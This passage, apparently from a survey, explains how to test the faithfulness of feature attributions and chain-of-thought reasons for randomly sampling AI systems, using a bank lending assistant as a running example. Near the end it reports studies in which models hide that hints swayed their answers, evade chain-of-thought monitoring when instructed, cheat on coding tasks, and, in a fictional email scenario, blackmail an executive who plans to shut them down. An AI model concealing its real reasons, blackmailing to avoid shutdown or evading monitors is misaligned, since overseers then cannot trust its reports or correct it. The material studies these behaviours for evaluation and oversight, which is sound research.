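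The earlier SHAP example shows the conflict. Adding the scores of 12.5 for income and 7.5 for the payment record to the starting rate of 40% correctly gives 60%. If the bank then hides the payment record, adding the income score alone gives 52.5%, but the true figure is 50%. Running SHAP again on the shortened application changes the income score to 10. Zhang and colleagues worry about a doctor who asks what insulin dose the system would recommend without one of the patient's test results, and finds that the answer contradicts the scores she has just read.

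A single set of additive scores can't match the approval rates for all four combinations of the two features. The closest fit misses each rate by 1.25 points. The bank can match them exactly by starting from 40 and adding 10 for income, 5 for the record and another 5 when both are present. But 20 features have more than a million combinations, and each might need its own term.

Zhang and colleagues get around this limit by calling an explanation truthful if it is exactly right about the part of the behaviour it covers, such as the separate effects of each feature, and leaves out the rest. This definition gives partial faithfulness a precise meaning, at least for explanations of this kind, and lets the bank measure how much it has omitted. In our example, the omission is 1.25 points, which would be hidden by the sampling error of about 5 points from 100 runs for each combination. On data such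 as film reviews and photographs, Zhang and colleagues' methods had errors up to 31.8 times lower than the alternatives they tested.

Bilodeau and colleagues' proof relies on models that can behave differently in different places. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attribution can fail even on very simple functions when a single group of features is correlated. The paper also includes a positive result for scores given to groups of features. In the lending example, the bank would credit income and payment record jointly with 20 points instead of dividing the points between them.

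### Limits on small decision trees

A surrogate tree avoids dividing credit among features because it tests them one after another. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies how deep such a tree must be to imitate a yes-or-no classifier. The tree may use only questions from a fixed, simple family, such as "is income above 2,500?". Its error is the share of cases where it disagrees with the classifier, and the goal is a limit on its depth that holds for any mix of cases.

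Classifiers provably fall into three groups, according to how well trees built from the permitted questions can approximate them. In the first group, trees cannot get arbitrarily close to the classifier. In the second, a tree can get as close as anyone likes, but no depth limit based on the desired accuracy holds for every mix of cases. In the third, one fixed depth is enough for any accuracy and any mix. There is no intermediate group in which the required depth grows gradually and predictably as the user asks for more accuracy.

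One illustration is a classifier that outputs yes inside a circle and no outside it, on a chart of applicants' incomes and debts. A decision tree that uses only income can't reproduce the circle, because it gives the same answer for all applicants with the same income, whatever their debts. If each test can use any straight line across the chart, a tree can approximate the circle as closely as required, but it needs more tests as applicants cluster more closely around the edge. If no applicants fall in a gap around the circle, a polygon drawn in the gap separates the two groups perfectly, so a fixed number of tests is enough.

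Bressan and colleagues' result is more encouraging for the bank than Suzuki and Wang's theorem, because it allows a small error and sometimes guarantees a tree of fixed depth. But that depth could still make the tree too large to read, since a tree that asks 30 questions in a row can have more than a billion endpoints. Bressan and colleagues also prove only that a suitable tree exists, not that anyone can find it efficiently. A tree that is wrong in 1% of cases would give 1,000 wrong explanations in 100,000 letters.

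The result covers only deterministic yes-or-no answers. The bank could apply it to a question such as "does the assistant approve this application more than half the time?", but the answer would be the same for 60/30/10 and 99/1/0. To recover the percentages, it would need a tree for each of several thresholds, or a tree that predicts the approval rate directly. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives an error bound for trees that predict numbers. For a system with d features that doesn't vary too wildly, the bound is proportional to the number of nodes raised to the power −1/d. To halve it, the bank would need 4 times as many nodes with two features and 1,024 times as many with ten. A well-chosen tree may have a much smaller error than the bound, but this isn't guaranteed.

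The percentages in a small tree of this kind also combine randomness in the assistant's decisions with differences between applications. An endpoint marked "60% approve" may group applications that the assistant approves 60% of the time with others that it approves always or hardly ever. If the bank wants to quote that figure to an applicant, it should first run her application 100 times and check that the assistant approves it about 60% of the time.

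## Tests of whether feature attributions hold up under randomness

The theorems on feature attribution concern the worst case, so a bank that wants to know whether the scores for its own assistant are any good has to test them. Researchers have two main ways to do this without human participants. They delete or change the features that a method ranks highest and check whether the output changes as predicted, or they build a known cause into a system and check whether the method finds it. Both tests work best when a system always gives the same output for the same input, and both need changes when it samples its answers at random.

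### Deleting the top-ranked features

If the payment record matters most to the assistant's answer, deleting it from the application should change the output more than deleting anything else. Researchers usually measure this in two ways. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the original answer when they delete the top-ranked features, and a large fall supports the explanation. Sufficiency is the fall when they keep only those features, so a small fall is better. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, applies both measures to language models, using the top 10% to 50% of tokens as ranked by LIME and SHAP. A third measure, infidelity, tests the sizes of the scores. The researcher alters the input in many random ways, uses the scores to predict each change in the output, and averages the squared errors.

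*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose our applicant's file states her income twice, on the form and on a payslip. Deleting the figure on the form leaves approvals at 60%, because the assistant can still read the payslip, while deleting the payment record lowers them to 50%. Comprehensiveness therefore favours an explanation that cites the payment record over one that cites the income on the form. But the assistant approves 50% of the time when it gets only the income and 45% when it gets only the payment record, so sufficiency favours the income. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the idea of faithfulness does not settle which comparisons an explanation has to get right. The bank must decide what it is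 claiming when it states its reasons before it can choose a test for them.

Deletion tests also rely on the system treating an incomplete input normally. An application with no income line may be unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in approvals could be a reaction to the odd form rather than to the lost information. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) points out that researchers can treat a feature as "missing" in several ways, and that the choice affects both the explanations and their faithfulness scores. The choice doesn't always matter much. In *SyntaxShap*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) found little difference between hiding words from a language model and replacing them with random words. The bank could check whether the choice matters for its system by blanking the income line in one version and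 inserting an average income in another.

### Planting a known cause

A deletion test doesn't show what the correct scores would have been, so a researcher who wants a known answer for comparison can train a model to rely on something she has chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a procedure in which the researcher adds words that give away the label to the training texts, confirms that the trained model uses them, and checks whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. Asking people which words matter is no substitute, because the model may use different ones.

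In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained the small model GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into 0.3% of the training reviews, using one actor only in positive reviews and another, the "bad" actor, only in negative ones. The model labelled 84% of positive test reviews correctly with the original names, but only 54% after the researchers inserted the bad actor. They then scored 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the bad actor and once with a random name, to see whether they could use the scores to tell the two apart. LIME and a new method that uses the model's internal signals both did better than Integrated Gradients. LIME needed 3,000 altered copies of a review, whereas the new method needed only one run of the model. However, the new method had an advantage because the researchers designed it after studying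 how GPT-2 processes these same inserted names.

A method that can find a planted name may still fail to find real causes, which are often weaker or consist of something missing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested attribution to a language model's internal features, using pairs of texts with small, known differences. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.792 at finding inserted sentiment but 0.520 at locating deletions. That weakness would matter to a lender, since applicants are often rejected for lacking something, such as a credit history.

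*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) takes its known causes from grammar instead. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for instance, the verb has to agree with "keys". This avoids the need to train a special model, but it assumes that a model that gets the verb right did so by using the right noun. Planting a cause avoids that assumption because the researcher confirms its effect. Researchers also apply this idea to model-written explanations, which they test by placing hints in prompts.

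### When the same input gives different answers

Suppose somebody who sees only the lending assistant's answers runs a deletion test. She runs an application once, deletes a feature, runs it again, and treats a changed answer as evidence that the feature mattered. If she deletes an irrelevant reference number, the probabilities of the three possible answers stay at 60/30/10. Two runs then match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so the answers differ 54% of the time. If she deletes the payment record and the probabilities become, say, 50/35/15, the answers differ 58% of the time. These rates are so close that one pair of runs gives her almost no evidence about whether a feature mattered.

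She can repair the test by comparing approval rates over many runs. The number she needs for each version of the application is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the approval rates before and after the deletion. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p to q. For a fall from 60% to 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 runs of each version. Testing 20 features against the same original would take 21 × 385 = 8,085 runs. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, about one of the 20 features would appear to matter even if none did.

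A bank that controls the sampler needs fewer runs if it reuses each run's random number, as in a replay. With an interval sampler that lists "approve" first, the two versions disagree about approval only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, and roughly 80 pairs of runs are enough. If the answer is a single token and the bank can read its probability, it doesn't need repeated runs. But if the assistant writes out its reasoning first, the probability of "approve" depends on the reasoning it sampled, and the bank has to average over many runs again. Planted-cause tests need the same care, since a researcher can't confirm from one changed answer that a system uses the planted cause.

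Amara and colleagues note that the usual faithfulness measures for generated text treat the prediction as fixed, even when the model samples it. They therefore add two measures based on the ten most probable next tokens given the full input. For both, the researcher keeps only the half of the input words that an attribution method scores highest. The first measure is the share of the original ten tokens that remain in the top ten, and the second is the total drop in the original ten tokens' probabilities.

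They used these measures to test SyntaxShap, their variant of SHAP that groups words by grammar. On short sentences with and without negation, the second measure, where lower is better, gave these results:

| How the words were scored | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.555 |
| SHAP with sampled orders | 0.684 | 0.251 |
| SyntaxShap, weighted version | 0.449 | 0.259 |

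SHAP with sampled orders did worse than random scores on one model and much better than random scores on the other, so a good result on one system is weak evidence that the method will do well on another.

Looking at ten tokens is better than looking at one, but in the second measure a rise in one token's probability can cancel a fall in another's. If the measure were applied to all three of the lending assistant's answers, it would always be zero, because their probabilities add up to 1. Adding up the absolute changes would avoid this. Amara and colleagues call for further methods that deal with randomness.

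### The probability of an output and the draw itself

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that feature scores for generated text mean little until researchers specify exactly what the scores explain. Nguyen says that to test scores for a whole reply, researchers should alter the prompt and recompute the probability of the original reply, because generating a new reply would test something else. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method. It runs the model over the tokens of its original response again and records their probabilities, without generating new text.

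This attributes the probability of an output. Suppose the assistant declined our applicant, and that it would decline her 10% of the time, or 25% of the time without her income and payment record. Those two features together lower the chance of a decline by 15 points, whatever the draw was. To attribute the draw, the bank would have to count the decline as 100%, because it happened. The starting rate and the features bring the total to 10%, and the random number accounts for the other 90 points. A letter that gives her income and payment record as the reasons for the decline would be especially misleading here, since both made a decline less likely.

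Even for a single token, feature attributions depend on whether the researcher explains the token's raw score, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to all three for each token in a model's answers to 120 questions. The resulting rankings of the prompt's words had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with each other.

Attributions are also harder to interpret when they include text the model has already written. In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the question. If the lending assistant writes "the applicant has missed payments" and then "decline", a method may credit the answer mainly to those earlier words. This wouldn't show that the application hardly mattered, because the application influenced those words. Chance also influenced them, so another run might have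 mentioned the applicant's steady job instead.

### Sampling error in SHAP and LIME

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out what happens to SHAP when a system draws its outputs at random. In the earlier SHAP example, the approval rate with income alone is added in the income score and subtracted in the payment record score. If the bank runs the assistant afresh for each score, it might estimate this rate as 52% for the first and 47% for the second. The two estimates then don't cancel, and the scores add up to 2.5 percentage points too much even if every other estimate is exact.

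Saving and reusing each result makes the scores add up again. With ten features, it also cuts the number of evaluations from 10,240 to 1,024. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing results can make the system look less random than it is, because the explanation relies on one saved answer when another run might have given a different one. Averaging many runs makes the scores more stable, but they then explain the average output rather than any single output.

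The bank can save averages, but they still contain sampling error. With 100 runs for each of the four combinations of income and payment record, the income score of 12.5 has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The payment record's true score is lower, at 7.5, but its estimated score would exceed the estimated income score in about a quarter of repeats.

The method's own random choices add further error. If the software picked the order of the two features at random ten times, those choices alone would give the income score a standard error of about 0.8 points, far less than the error from the assistant's draws. Sampling orders can cause larger errors when there are many features whose effects depend on each other. LIME would need 300,000 runs for one explanation if it used 3,000 altered copies with 100 runs each. Fixing the explanation software's seed would make its random choices repeatable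 but not more accurate.

### Retraining with another seed

Randomness in training can change the explanation even when the answer stays the same. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, 200 times to classify press articles as news or opinion. Every run used the same 8,000 French-language articles from the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. Only the seed differed, which set the starting weights of the classification layers, the order of the articles and the signals that dropout switched off. The models classified between 93.1% and 96.6% of test articles correctly. The researchers then selected groups of models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, such as the 100 most accurate.

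To explain the predictions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network to divide the credit among the words. They compared the explanations from different models for two news texts of about 50 tokens each. On a scale where 1 means identical explanations and 0 means unrelated ones, the correlation was between 0.12 and 0.18 for one text and between 0.34 and 0.47 for the other, depending on the group of models. For one news article, the explanations from two seeds emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while those from a third emphasised "parties", "government" and "the European Union". All three models had classified the article correctly.

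Bogaert and colleagues also tried a simpler model, a logistic regression that uses 19 features of the language, such as adjectives and quotation marks. Its training always reaches the same solution, so its explanations never vary, but its accuracy was only 88.9%. Adding nine features based on CamemBERT's explanations raised this to 89.6%, which was not a significant improvement. On articles from another newspaper, the added features raised accuracy from 76.8% to 80.6%, while the best CamemBERT model reached 90.5%. The logistic regression's explanations weren't fully faithful, because they highlight individual words and so can't show the effect of two features that describe the whole article, one of which is average word length.

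Bogaert and colleagues leave open whether the correlations are low because the models use different words or because the explanation method describes them badly. If the models do differ, each explanation may be faithful to its own model, and a bank that has installed one model can still explain that one. But the bank shouldn't suggest that its training data could only have produced a model that decides for those reasons. Two texts and one explanation method are also limited evidence, and CamemBERT is very small by current standards.

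Later work on other systems has found similar results. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that when 50 models were trained on the same data with different seeds, the SHAP ranking was unstable for 23% of pairs of features. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that image classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can agree on an image's class but still differ markedly in which parts of it they score highest. Broader summaries may be more stable. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), correlations between models' scores for image regions stayed stable across seeds, although maps for single images are known to vary. Such summaries would be more useful to an auditor who wants to know what drives referrals in general than to an applicant who asks about her own case.

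### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods can give different scores for the same trained model even without randomness. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods disagreed substantially and practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the conflict. In the lending example, deleting one feature at a time gives income a score of 15 and the payment record 10, while SHAP gives them 12.5 and 7.5.

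Infidelity can't show which method is better, because the result depends on which features the test hides. If the test hides one feature at a time, the deletion scores predict each fall exactly and SHAP is off by 2.5 points. If the test hides both features, SHAP correctly predicts a fall of 20 points and the deletion scores predict 25. The methods measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are accurate, and Xie and Al-Moubayed argue that it should not replace a test of causes.

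### Reporting averages and intervals

The bank could treat this variation as an ordinary measurement problem and report each score as an average with an interval around it. With 100 runs per combination, the income score would typically be 12.5 points with a 95% interval from 3 to 22, and the payment record score 7.5 points with an interval from −2 to 17. This handles sampling error well, since that error shrinks with more runs. But narrowing the income interval to 2 points either side would take about 9,400 runs in total, for a system with only two features.

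Averaging works less well for differences between trained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that, on synthetic data, SHAP scores became steady after averaging about 25 models. The bank would have to train 25 assistants to do this, and the average might describe none of them. If half relied only on income and half only on the payment record, the average would suggest that both mattered equally. Bogaert and colleagues consider sorting explanations into clusters instead, but the bank would still have several explanations to give an applicant who expected one.

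The explanation also gets longer and harder to read. Bogaert and colleagues plotted how each word's score varied across 100 models, and they acknowledge that the result is less simple, since every word in the text had some weight. A bank letter with four reasons would need twelve numbers, a score and two limits for each reason, and a sentence explaining what an interval is. The bank could shorten the letter by omitting any reason whose interval includes zero. In our example, the letter would then mention income but omit the payment record, which does affect the approval rate, only because the bank hadn't run the assistant often enough.

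## Tests of the explanations language models give of themselves

If applicants find scores and intervals too hard to read, a bank could have the lending assistant write the reasons. The text would be short and fluent, but the assistant samples its reasons as well as its answers. For the same file and the same answer, "refer", it might cite the applicant's short time in her job in one run and her debts in the next.

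Suppose the assistant writes its reasons, r, before its answer, y. The probability of the answer is then an average over all the reasons it might have written:

Q(y | x) = Σ Q(r | x) × Q(y | x, r)

For example, half of the runs on our application might focus on steady work and end in "approve" 90% of the time, while the other half focus on debts and end in "approve" 30% of the time. The overall approval rate would still be 60%.

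Reasons a language model gives after its answer can't have affected that answer, but even reasons it gives first may not describe how it produced the answer. The model does a huge amount of arithmetic for every token, and none of it has to appear in the text. Training favours text that resembles human writing or leads to high-scoring answers, and neither requires an accurate account of that arithmetic.

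### The hint experiment

Researchers can't simply read the true reasons off the network, so they plant a cause they know about, as they do when they test feature attributions. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases where the answer moves to the hinted option.
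4. Count how often the stated reasons in those cases mention the hint.

If the hint moved the answer and the reasons omit it, the reader doesn't learn about something that made the difference.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint counted as having changed the answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs, or about 29%. Software then searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, and a panel of three language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

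### Correcting for answers that change by chance

In the third step, a chance change can look like an effect, as it can in a deletion test on a single pair of runs. Suppose a researcher adds "A senior underwriter would refer this application" to our applicant's file, and the assistant ignores it. The first run gives something other than "refer" 70% of the time, and the second gives "refer" 30% of the time, so the assistant appears to follow the hint in 21% of pairs. The experiment counts the reasons in those pairs as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint had no effect on the answer.

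Suppose the hint raises the rate of "refer" answers from 30% to 50% and never turns a "refer" into another answer. Then 30 of every 50 hinted "refer" answers would have been "refer" without the hint, and only the other 40% depended on it. An assistant that mentioned the hint exactly when it made the difference would therefore score 40%. Keeping only the pairs in which the first answer wasn't "refer" doesn't help, because the first answer was a separate random draw.

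A simple correction for chance uses the answers that move to unhinted options. Suppose that on 100 four-option questions, 30 answers move to the hinted option and 6 move to each of the other two. If chance moves spread evenly, about 6 of the 30 were due to chance and 24 to the hint. If 12 of the 30 chains of thought mention the hint, the corrected mention rate is 12/24, or 50%, rather than 12/30, or 40%.

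A better correction is to run each question many times. Macar and colleagues had a small DeepSeek model answer MMLU questions 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. This removes most, but not all, questions on which the hint had no effect. If the probability of the hinted answer is near 50% with or without the hint, sampling error alone produces a rise that large about 8% of the time. The method also selects questions rather than runs, so it can't show whether a particular hinted answer depended on the hint. Testing that would require replaying the run without the hint, using the same random numbers.

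Young instead ran each version once, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. This removes deliberate random sampling, but rounding effects on the outside servers remain, and almost any added sentence might change the answer when two options were almost equally likely. Such chance changes would lower the measured rates if the model's stated reasons didn't mention the hint. Adding a neutral sentence of about the same length would have been a useful control.

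### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts, they added misleading cues to prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or an answer credited to an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

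Those models had no special training in reasoning, and some researchers hoped that models trained to reason would give a fuller account. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using the six kinds of hint that Young later adopted. According to Young, when a hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

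The newer models Young tested varied widely. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints in 39.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. The developer and the training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Young also cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A bank therefore can't assume that the rate from one experiment applies to the influences on its own assistant.

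The rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A small difference between two experiments may therefore come from the classification method rather than the models.

Young's most important result for the applicant is probably that a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a bank that copied only the final answer into its letter would lose much of the information.

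OpenAI tests a related property called monitorability, which is how well a reader of a model's chain of thought can work out what influenced the model or what it did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performs a task and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about it. In hint experiments, Sol judges whether an added cue affected Astra's answer. Other tests ask which steps Astra took, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of cases with the influence or behaviour in question that Sol detects and the share of cases without it that Sol correctly identifies.

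OpenAI also uses cross-fitting to filter out cases dominated by noise. Cross-fitting generally means choosing cases with one part of the data and scoring them with another, so that the same chance fluctuation doesn't affect both steps. OpenAI doesn't report a hint test if fewer than 10% of the cases show a detectable effect.

Astra's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains. But the gap remained in a test with health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted the distribution of Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers in that test cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so someone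 who read only the answers would have learned more about the opinion's influence from Astra. This is the reverse of the pattern Young found.

Astra can also follow instructions about the form of its reasoning text, such as alternating capital and small letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it did so 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. These last tests show what the model can do when instructed, so they are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless treats the trend as a reason to develop ways of auditing models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

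Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning steps. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning text.

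A bank choosing between models would have trouble comparing the faithfulness of their explanations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI measure and report faithfulness differently.

### Whether leaving out the hint makes the reasons unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A few sentences can't report everything that a large network computes, so everything an explanation says may be true even if it omits the hint.

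They first repeated the usual experiment on three small models with greedy decoding. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains of thought behind the changed answers omitted the hint. Then they switched to sampling and generated 128 responses to each question. They measured the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that moved to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. Zaman and Srivastava average the result over questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a tag in the prompt's formatting or a pattern of black squares, extra responses made little difference.

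The experiment shows clearly that whether a model mentions a cause can be a matter of chance. It is less convincing as a defence of the reasons models give. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its responses to each question, a set of 16 responses would include at least one mention about 90% of the time. The applicant gets only one letter, and at that rate 87% of letters would omit the cause.

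Zaman and Srivastava's stronger argument comes from tests that alter the reasoning. They took chains of thought that omitted the hint and replaced each with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one, 60% of the time. Those chains of thought were helping to produce the answer, even though they didn't mention the hint. But text can help to produce an answer without describing why the model gave it. Suppose the assistant wrote about an applicant's debts because of her surname, and then declined her because of what it had written. The debts would be part of the cause, but a letter that mentioned only the debts would leave out the role of her surname, which is what she most needed to know.

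### Resampling from inside the reasoning

A hint experiment can test only the causes that a researcher thinks of planting. Another method tests whether each sentence in the model's written reasoning affected the final answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut off a chain of thought just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times, which usually produces a different sentence there. They also let it continue 100 times from just after the original sentence. If the two sets of final answers differ, the sentence mattered.

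They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(y) × log[p(y) / q(y)]

Here p is the share of each answer when the model writes a different sentence, and q is the share when it keeps the original. In the lending example, suppose the assistant's probabilities for the three answers are 60%, 30% and 10% without the sentence "The missed payment is a serious concern" and 20%, 40% and 40% with it. Then D is 0.6 log 3 + 0.3 log 0.75 + 0.1 log 0.25, or about 0.43 with natural logarithms. If the sentence doesn't change the probabilities, D is zero. The researchers ignore continuations whose replacement sentence means much the same as the original, because these reveal little about what happens without it.

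Bogdan and colleagues tested 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted five digits of four bits each, which gives 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell until the thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. The chance then rose sharply. The calculations that followed were necessary, but the model was likely to do them once it had chosen that plan.

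Deleting a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model often writes the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. In their fictional scenario, an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive, and their chains of thought include statements about self-preservation that a reader would naturally take as the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Across four models, these statements disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the divergence scale. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect. Macar and colleagues caution that something like self-preservation could still operate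 inside the models without depending on the statements about it.

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study how unmentioned hints work. They took chains of thought that followed a hint without mentioning it and pasted the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in hinted runs. They call this "nudged reasoning", and it suggests that a checker could read every sentence without finding one that is plainly false.

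A bias may be visible only across many runs. In a hiring experiment, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a CV, changing only the candidate's name, and grouped similar sentences together. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified pushed the model towards refusing an interview. Differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between candidates with stereotypically Black female and White male names, although the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. The chains of thought almost never mentioned race or sex as a reason, so no single chain would have revealed the bias. A bank could look for the same kind of bias by comparing the reasons its assistant gives for matched applications.

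Resampling also gives a more useful account of a single draw than a random number does. Suppose our applicant's run ended in "decline". The chance of that outcome was 10% at the start and 40% once the assistant had written that the missed payment was a serious concern. The bank can then point to the sentence after which a decline became more likely, and she can dispute it. However, the assistant wrote that sentence partly by chance, and the later draws were also chance. The method also takes a lot of computation. The chains of thought that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so resampling every sentence 100 times would take about 14,400 continuations to explain one answer.

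### Whether models can describe their own tendencies

Asking the assistant how it usually behaves would take much less work. Conde and colleagues, who warned about textbook answers, add that models may be unable to observe the processes behind their own output. As a simple demonstration, they suggest asking a model to rate how familiar some words are and then asking how it arrived at the ratings.

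Describing a tendency may be easier than describing a cause. Young cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. This shows that models have some information about their own abilities, but predicting that they would approve a certain application 60% of the time is a different skill. The Gemini models that described an even policy but failed to follow it give reason for caution about such predictions, although Gu and colleagues didn't ask them to forecast their own choices.

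A stated frequency is easy to check, unlike a stated cause. The bank could ask the assistant what share of runs on a file would end in each answer, and compare its reply with 100 actual runs. It would have to ask several times, because the forecast also varies from run to run. It should also ask a different model to forecast the assistant's answers from the same file. If the other model does just as well, the assistant is probably judging the application as any reader would, without special knowledge of itself. In practice, the bank may as well skip the forecast and use the frequencies from the 100 runs.

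### Using unfaithful reasons to check an answer

Reasons that don't describe how a model reached its answer can still help someone judge the answer. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid however its author found it. If a model reviewing a loan application writes that the applicant missed two payments in March, an underwriter can check the file, and if the claim is true, she has learned something relevant to the loan. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether such reasons also lead them to rely on wrong answers.

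*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example that supports this use. A small Llama model got an algebra question wrong. When the researchers hinted at the correct answer, the model produced a clean derivation of it and never mentioned the hint. The explanation was unfaithful, but it would still have helped a student who checked the steps.

GPT-4o-mini was worse at detecting unfaithful reasoning when the answer was wrong. Angdembay and colleagues had it score 1,303 chains of thought for unfaithfulness without seeing the correct answers. People had already labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. The model scored an unfaithful chain higher than a faithful one 83% of the time when the answers were correct and 68% when they were wrong, where guessing would give 50%. About 69% of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers,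 so most of it fell where the model was less accurate. The labels are also human judgements, since the labellers couldn't observe the true process either.

A standard automatic test removes one reasoning step at a time and treats a large change in the answer as a sign of faithfulness. It did worse than guessing, ranking the faithful chain of thought higher only 35% of the time. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a rationalisation built around one answer stops leading to that answer when a step is removed. This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that deleted ideas can return.

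Checking also fails to answer some questions that matter to an applicant. An underwriter can confirm that the debts in the letter exist and would justify a refusal, but she can't tell from the letter whether the assistant would have treated another applicant with the same debts the same way. The bank has to change the file and run the assistant again to find out.

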